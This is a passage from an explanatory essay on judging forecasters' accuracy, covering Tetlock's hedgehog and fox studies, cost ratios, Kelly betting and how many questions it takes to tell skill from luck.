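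The same calculation applies to the weather models. Taking their predictions as plain warnings, someone who followed HRES instead of Aurora would protect 114 more times for every 100 heat records, and would be protected against 26 more of them. That is worth doing if an unprotected record costs more than about 4.3 times as much as protection. (Since the two models have similar discrimination, such a person could also follow Aurora and protect whenever its forecast comes close to a record.)

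People need to set the ratio before they know the outcome. Otherwise an admirer of the rock can choose 5 and an admirer of the reckless forecaster can choose 15. A high ratio also seems obvious after a disaster, and a low one after a run of false alarms.

Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe how this happens in intelligence work. Critics blamed US agencies for failing to connect the evidence before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for connecting too much when they concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An agency can respond by lowering its threshold for warnings after a miss and raising it after a false alarm, but this only trades one kind of mistake for the other without making the agency more accurate. Tetlock and Mellers want agencies to measure accuracy separately from the choice of threshold, because two equally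 skilled analysts can disagree about which mistake is worse.

With a fixed ratio, expected cost is a proper score but not a strictly proper one, because a forecast only has to be on the right side of the threshold. At a ratio of ten, the reckless forecaster could replace each 50% with 99% and the decision-maker would still pay 50. Decision value is therefore a good measure of whether forecasts helped a particular person, but it doesn't reliably detect overconfidence.

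Some people think probabilities are of little use for catastrophes. Nassim Taleb and his co-authors called the research on superforecasters a "masquerade", arguing that tournaments can't measure extreme risks. Tetlock and colleagues replied that the tournaments were meant to improve accuracy on questions that settle soon, not to measure extreme risks, and that policymakers have to decide how many false alarms to accept. They conceded that forecasting methods may help less as events become rarer, and that nobody yet knew how rare an event must be before the methods stop helping.

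Tetlock and colleagues also argue that people who favour precaution still rely on unstated probabilities. Otherwise anyone with a frightening story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. They ask what a president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. If an unprotected pandemic costs 50 times as much as preparing for it, preparation is worthwhile at any probability above 2%, so the new estimate would have changed the decision from not preparing to preparing.

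### Tetlock's adjustments for bold forecasters

In a 20-year study of political experts, Tetlock tested whether extra credit could rescue bold forecasters. He called experts who rely on one big idea hedgehogs, and those who draw on many ideas and doubt their own conclusions foxes. Hedgehogs gave too much probability to change, used 0% and 100% more often and were less accurate. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's 2005 book of that name, describes what happened when he adjusted the scores:

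- Adjusting for how hard the questions were helped both groups, so hedgehogs didn't catch up.
- No reasonable amount of extra credit for correct extreme forecasts made up for the hedgehogs' failures.
- Partial credit for near misses helped hedgehogs more, because they had more misses, but only implausibly large amounts closed the gap.
- Both groups disputed the official outcomes about equally often, so allowing for these disputes didn't help hedgehogs catch up either.

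Tetlock also used value adjustments, which count some kinds of mistake more heavily than others. Someone who warned of a war that never came might say that a false alarm was better than a miss. The hedgehogs still did badly after this adjustment too, although it can easily change a ranking. In the 100-question example, the reckless forecaster's Brier score becomes better than the base-rate forecaster's once each break counts about 3.4 times as much as each non-break. Giving breaks extra weight also encourages forecasters to exaggerate, so a fixed ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm is a safer way to allow for values.

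LeCompte lists seven excuses that experts made for failed forecasts. They said, for example, that an unlikely shock had intervened, that the event had almost happened, that it would still happen later, or that they had made "the right mistake". Hedgehogs used these excuses more and often refused to accept the near-miss excuse from their rivals.

The excuses affected what the experts learned. Tetlock compared how much they changed their minds with how much Bayes' theorem required. Hedgehogs changed their views by 80% of the required amount after a correct forecast, but by only 19% after a wrong one. Foxes changed theirs by about the same amount in both cases, 60% after a correct forecast and 59% after a wrong one.

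A forecaster may be right that an event came close to happening, or that a false alarm is better than a miss. But a forecaster who decides this afterwards can choose whichever excuse fits. If people agree beforehand to use the CRPS, every forecaster whose date is slightly wrong gets partial credit. They can also set the penalties for false alarms and misses beforehand, so that everyone knows how much better a false alarm is than a miss.

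The Long Now Foundation (2007) summarised Tetlock's work as showing that hedgehogs do worse overall but occasionally get the most far-fetched predictions right. They would get some of these right by luck alone. In Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011), Robin Hanson discusses a better defence of hedgehogs, which is that they are good at conditional forecasts, such as how much the economy will grow if the government adopts a large stimulus.

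Evaluators can test conditional forecasts by asking for a probability under each condition and cancelling the questions whose condition doesn't come true. Honest forecasting remains the best strategy because the outcome being forecast doesn't affect whether a question counts. Scoring only extreme outcomes lacks this safeguard, since the outcome then decides which forecasts are scored. The drawback of conditional questions is that many of them are never scored.

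### Betting and wealth

Betting markets offer another way to keep score. In Kelly betting, named after John Kelly, who described it in 1956, people stake a share of their wealth that depends on how far their probability differs from the market's. If a contract that pays $1 for a break costs *m* and the bettor gives the break a higher probability *p*, the share is

(*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

If the break comes, this bet multiplies the bettor's wealth by *p*/*m*. If it doesn't, the bet multiplies it by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*). These are the likelihood ratios between the bettor and the market, so each time the bettor's wealth doubles, their log score gains one bit on the market's. A person who gives the break a 40% chance when the price is 2 cents stakes 39% of their money. They end up with 20 times their starting money if they win and 0.61 times if they lose.

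If the four forecasters bet on the 100 breaks one after another, with every contract priced at 5 cents and no fees, the informed forecaster finishes with about 6,500 times the starting amount and the reckless one with about a thousandth of it. The base-rate forecaster agrees with the price, so it never bets. The rock stakes everything on each "no" and loses everything at the first break.

Kelly betting rewards honest probabilities only if people want their money to grow as fast as possible in the long run. Someone who wants the highest average payoff from one bet would stake everything whenever the price looks too low. At a price of 2 cents, someone who puts the chance at 40% would expect staking everything to return 20 times their money on average, compared with about 8 times under Kelly betting. They would also expect to lose everything 60% of the time.

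A bettor can get rich through recklessness and luck. If 1,000 people each stake everything on a different break with a 2% chance, buying contracts at 2 cents that pay $1 if the break happens, about 20 will multiply their money by 50 and the rest will lose everything. A fair comparison of bettors therefore has to include the accounts that went bankrupt.

Contract prices can also stay far from what people believe when a break is distant, because buyers' money is tied up until the contract pays out. Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and pays $1 after ten years if a break has come by then. Someone who could earn 5% a year elsewhere would turn 30 cents into 49 cents over that time, so the contract is a good investment only if the chance of a break is above 49%. A person who believes the chance is 40% thinks the price is too low but would still do better to invest elsewhere. A sceptic who is certain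 that no break will come would pay at most 61 cents for the opposite contract.

*Scoring Rules*, an Alignment Forum entry, notes that scoring people by their profits discourages forecasts on long-term questions. Lending them money to bet with makes the results depend heavily on the interest rate. The log score avoids both problems because people can state a probability for 2040 without committing money until then, but this gives them less reason to take the question seriously.

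### Choosing questions on which forecasters disagree

A reader learns little from questions on which everyone gives nearly the same probability. If the informed forecaster's probabilities are right, the eight questions given 50% produce an average lead of 9.6 bits over the base-rate forecaster. The other 92 add only 3.3 bits, so asking just the eight questions at 50% would provide about three-quarters of the evidence.

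Forecasters can find such questions by each giving rough probabilities for a long list and keeping the ones where their numbers differ most. They have to do this before anyone knows the answers. Each side could propose half of the list, so that neither fills it with subjects it knows better. Both could also revise their numbers before the forecasts become final, so that nobody is judged by a hurried guess, which is what happened in the bet on Olympiad gold.

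Tetlock and Mellers recommend a similar arrangement for disputes about intelligence, in which rival camps agree beforehand on tests that could change their minds. In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner propose a kind of consumer magazine that would track how well representatives of rival views forecast in different fields. They expected that it would be hard to find sponsors, and also hard to find pundits willing to make claims clear enough to test. The US intelligence tournaments avoided the second problem by using common questions and predetermined criteria, as *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) describes.

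An agreement should also state how many bits each forecaster gains or loses under each result. The forecasters can handle near misses by giving probabilities for several ranges, such as growth of less than twice the trend, two to four times, and more than four times. Someone who expected five times the trend and sees three times is then scored on the probability they gave the middle range, and nobody has to decide afterwards whether the forecast was close enough.

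### Telling skill from luck

The number of questions needed depends mostly on how far apart the forecasters' probabilities are. In each of the table's three pairs, the bold forecaster gives one probability on every question and the cautious forecaster gives another. The middle columns show roughly how many questions it takes, on average, for the forecaster who is right to build a ten-to-one lead. The last column applies when a reader fixes the number of questions in advance and judges by how many breaks occur. It shows how many questions are needed for the bold forecaster to win at least 80% of the time when the bold forecaster is right and at most 5% of the time when the cautious one is right.

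| Probabilities (bold, cautious) | Ten-to-one lead if bold is right | Ten-to-one lead if cautious is right | Fixed number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16%, 8% | 67 | 82 | about 100 |
| 20%, 5% | 16 | 25 | 27 |
| 40%, 2% | 2.5 | 5.5 | 7 |

A ten-to-one lead is good evidence but not proof. If the cautious forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, the bold one has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching such a lead by luck. That limit holds even if the reader checks after every question and stops as soon as the lead appears. It doesn't hold if the reader watches hundreds of bold forecasters and picks the one with the biggest lead.

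All these numbers assume that the questions are independent, which breaks in a single field rarely are. As a rough guide, if every pair of outcomes has a correlation *r*, then *n* questions are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 27 questions are worth about 7.5, and no number of questions is worth more than ten. A reader could then never collect enough evidence from such questions to separate 20% from 5% as reliably as in the table. Separating 40% from 2% would still be possible, but would take about 21 questions instead of seven. To test smaller disagreements, forecasters would need questions from several fields, or from years far enough apart that one advance doesn't decide most of the answers.
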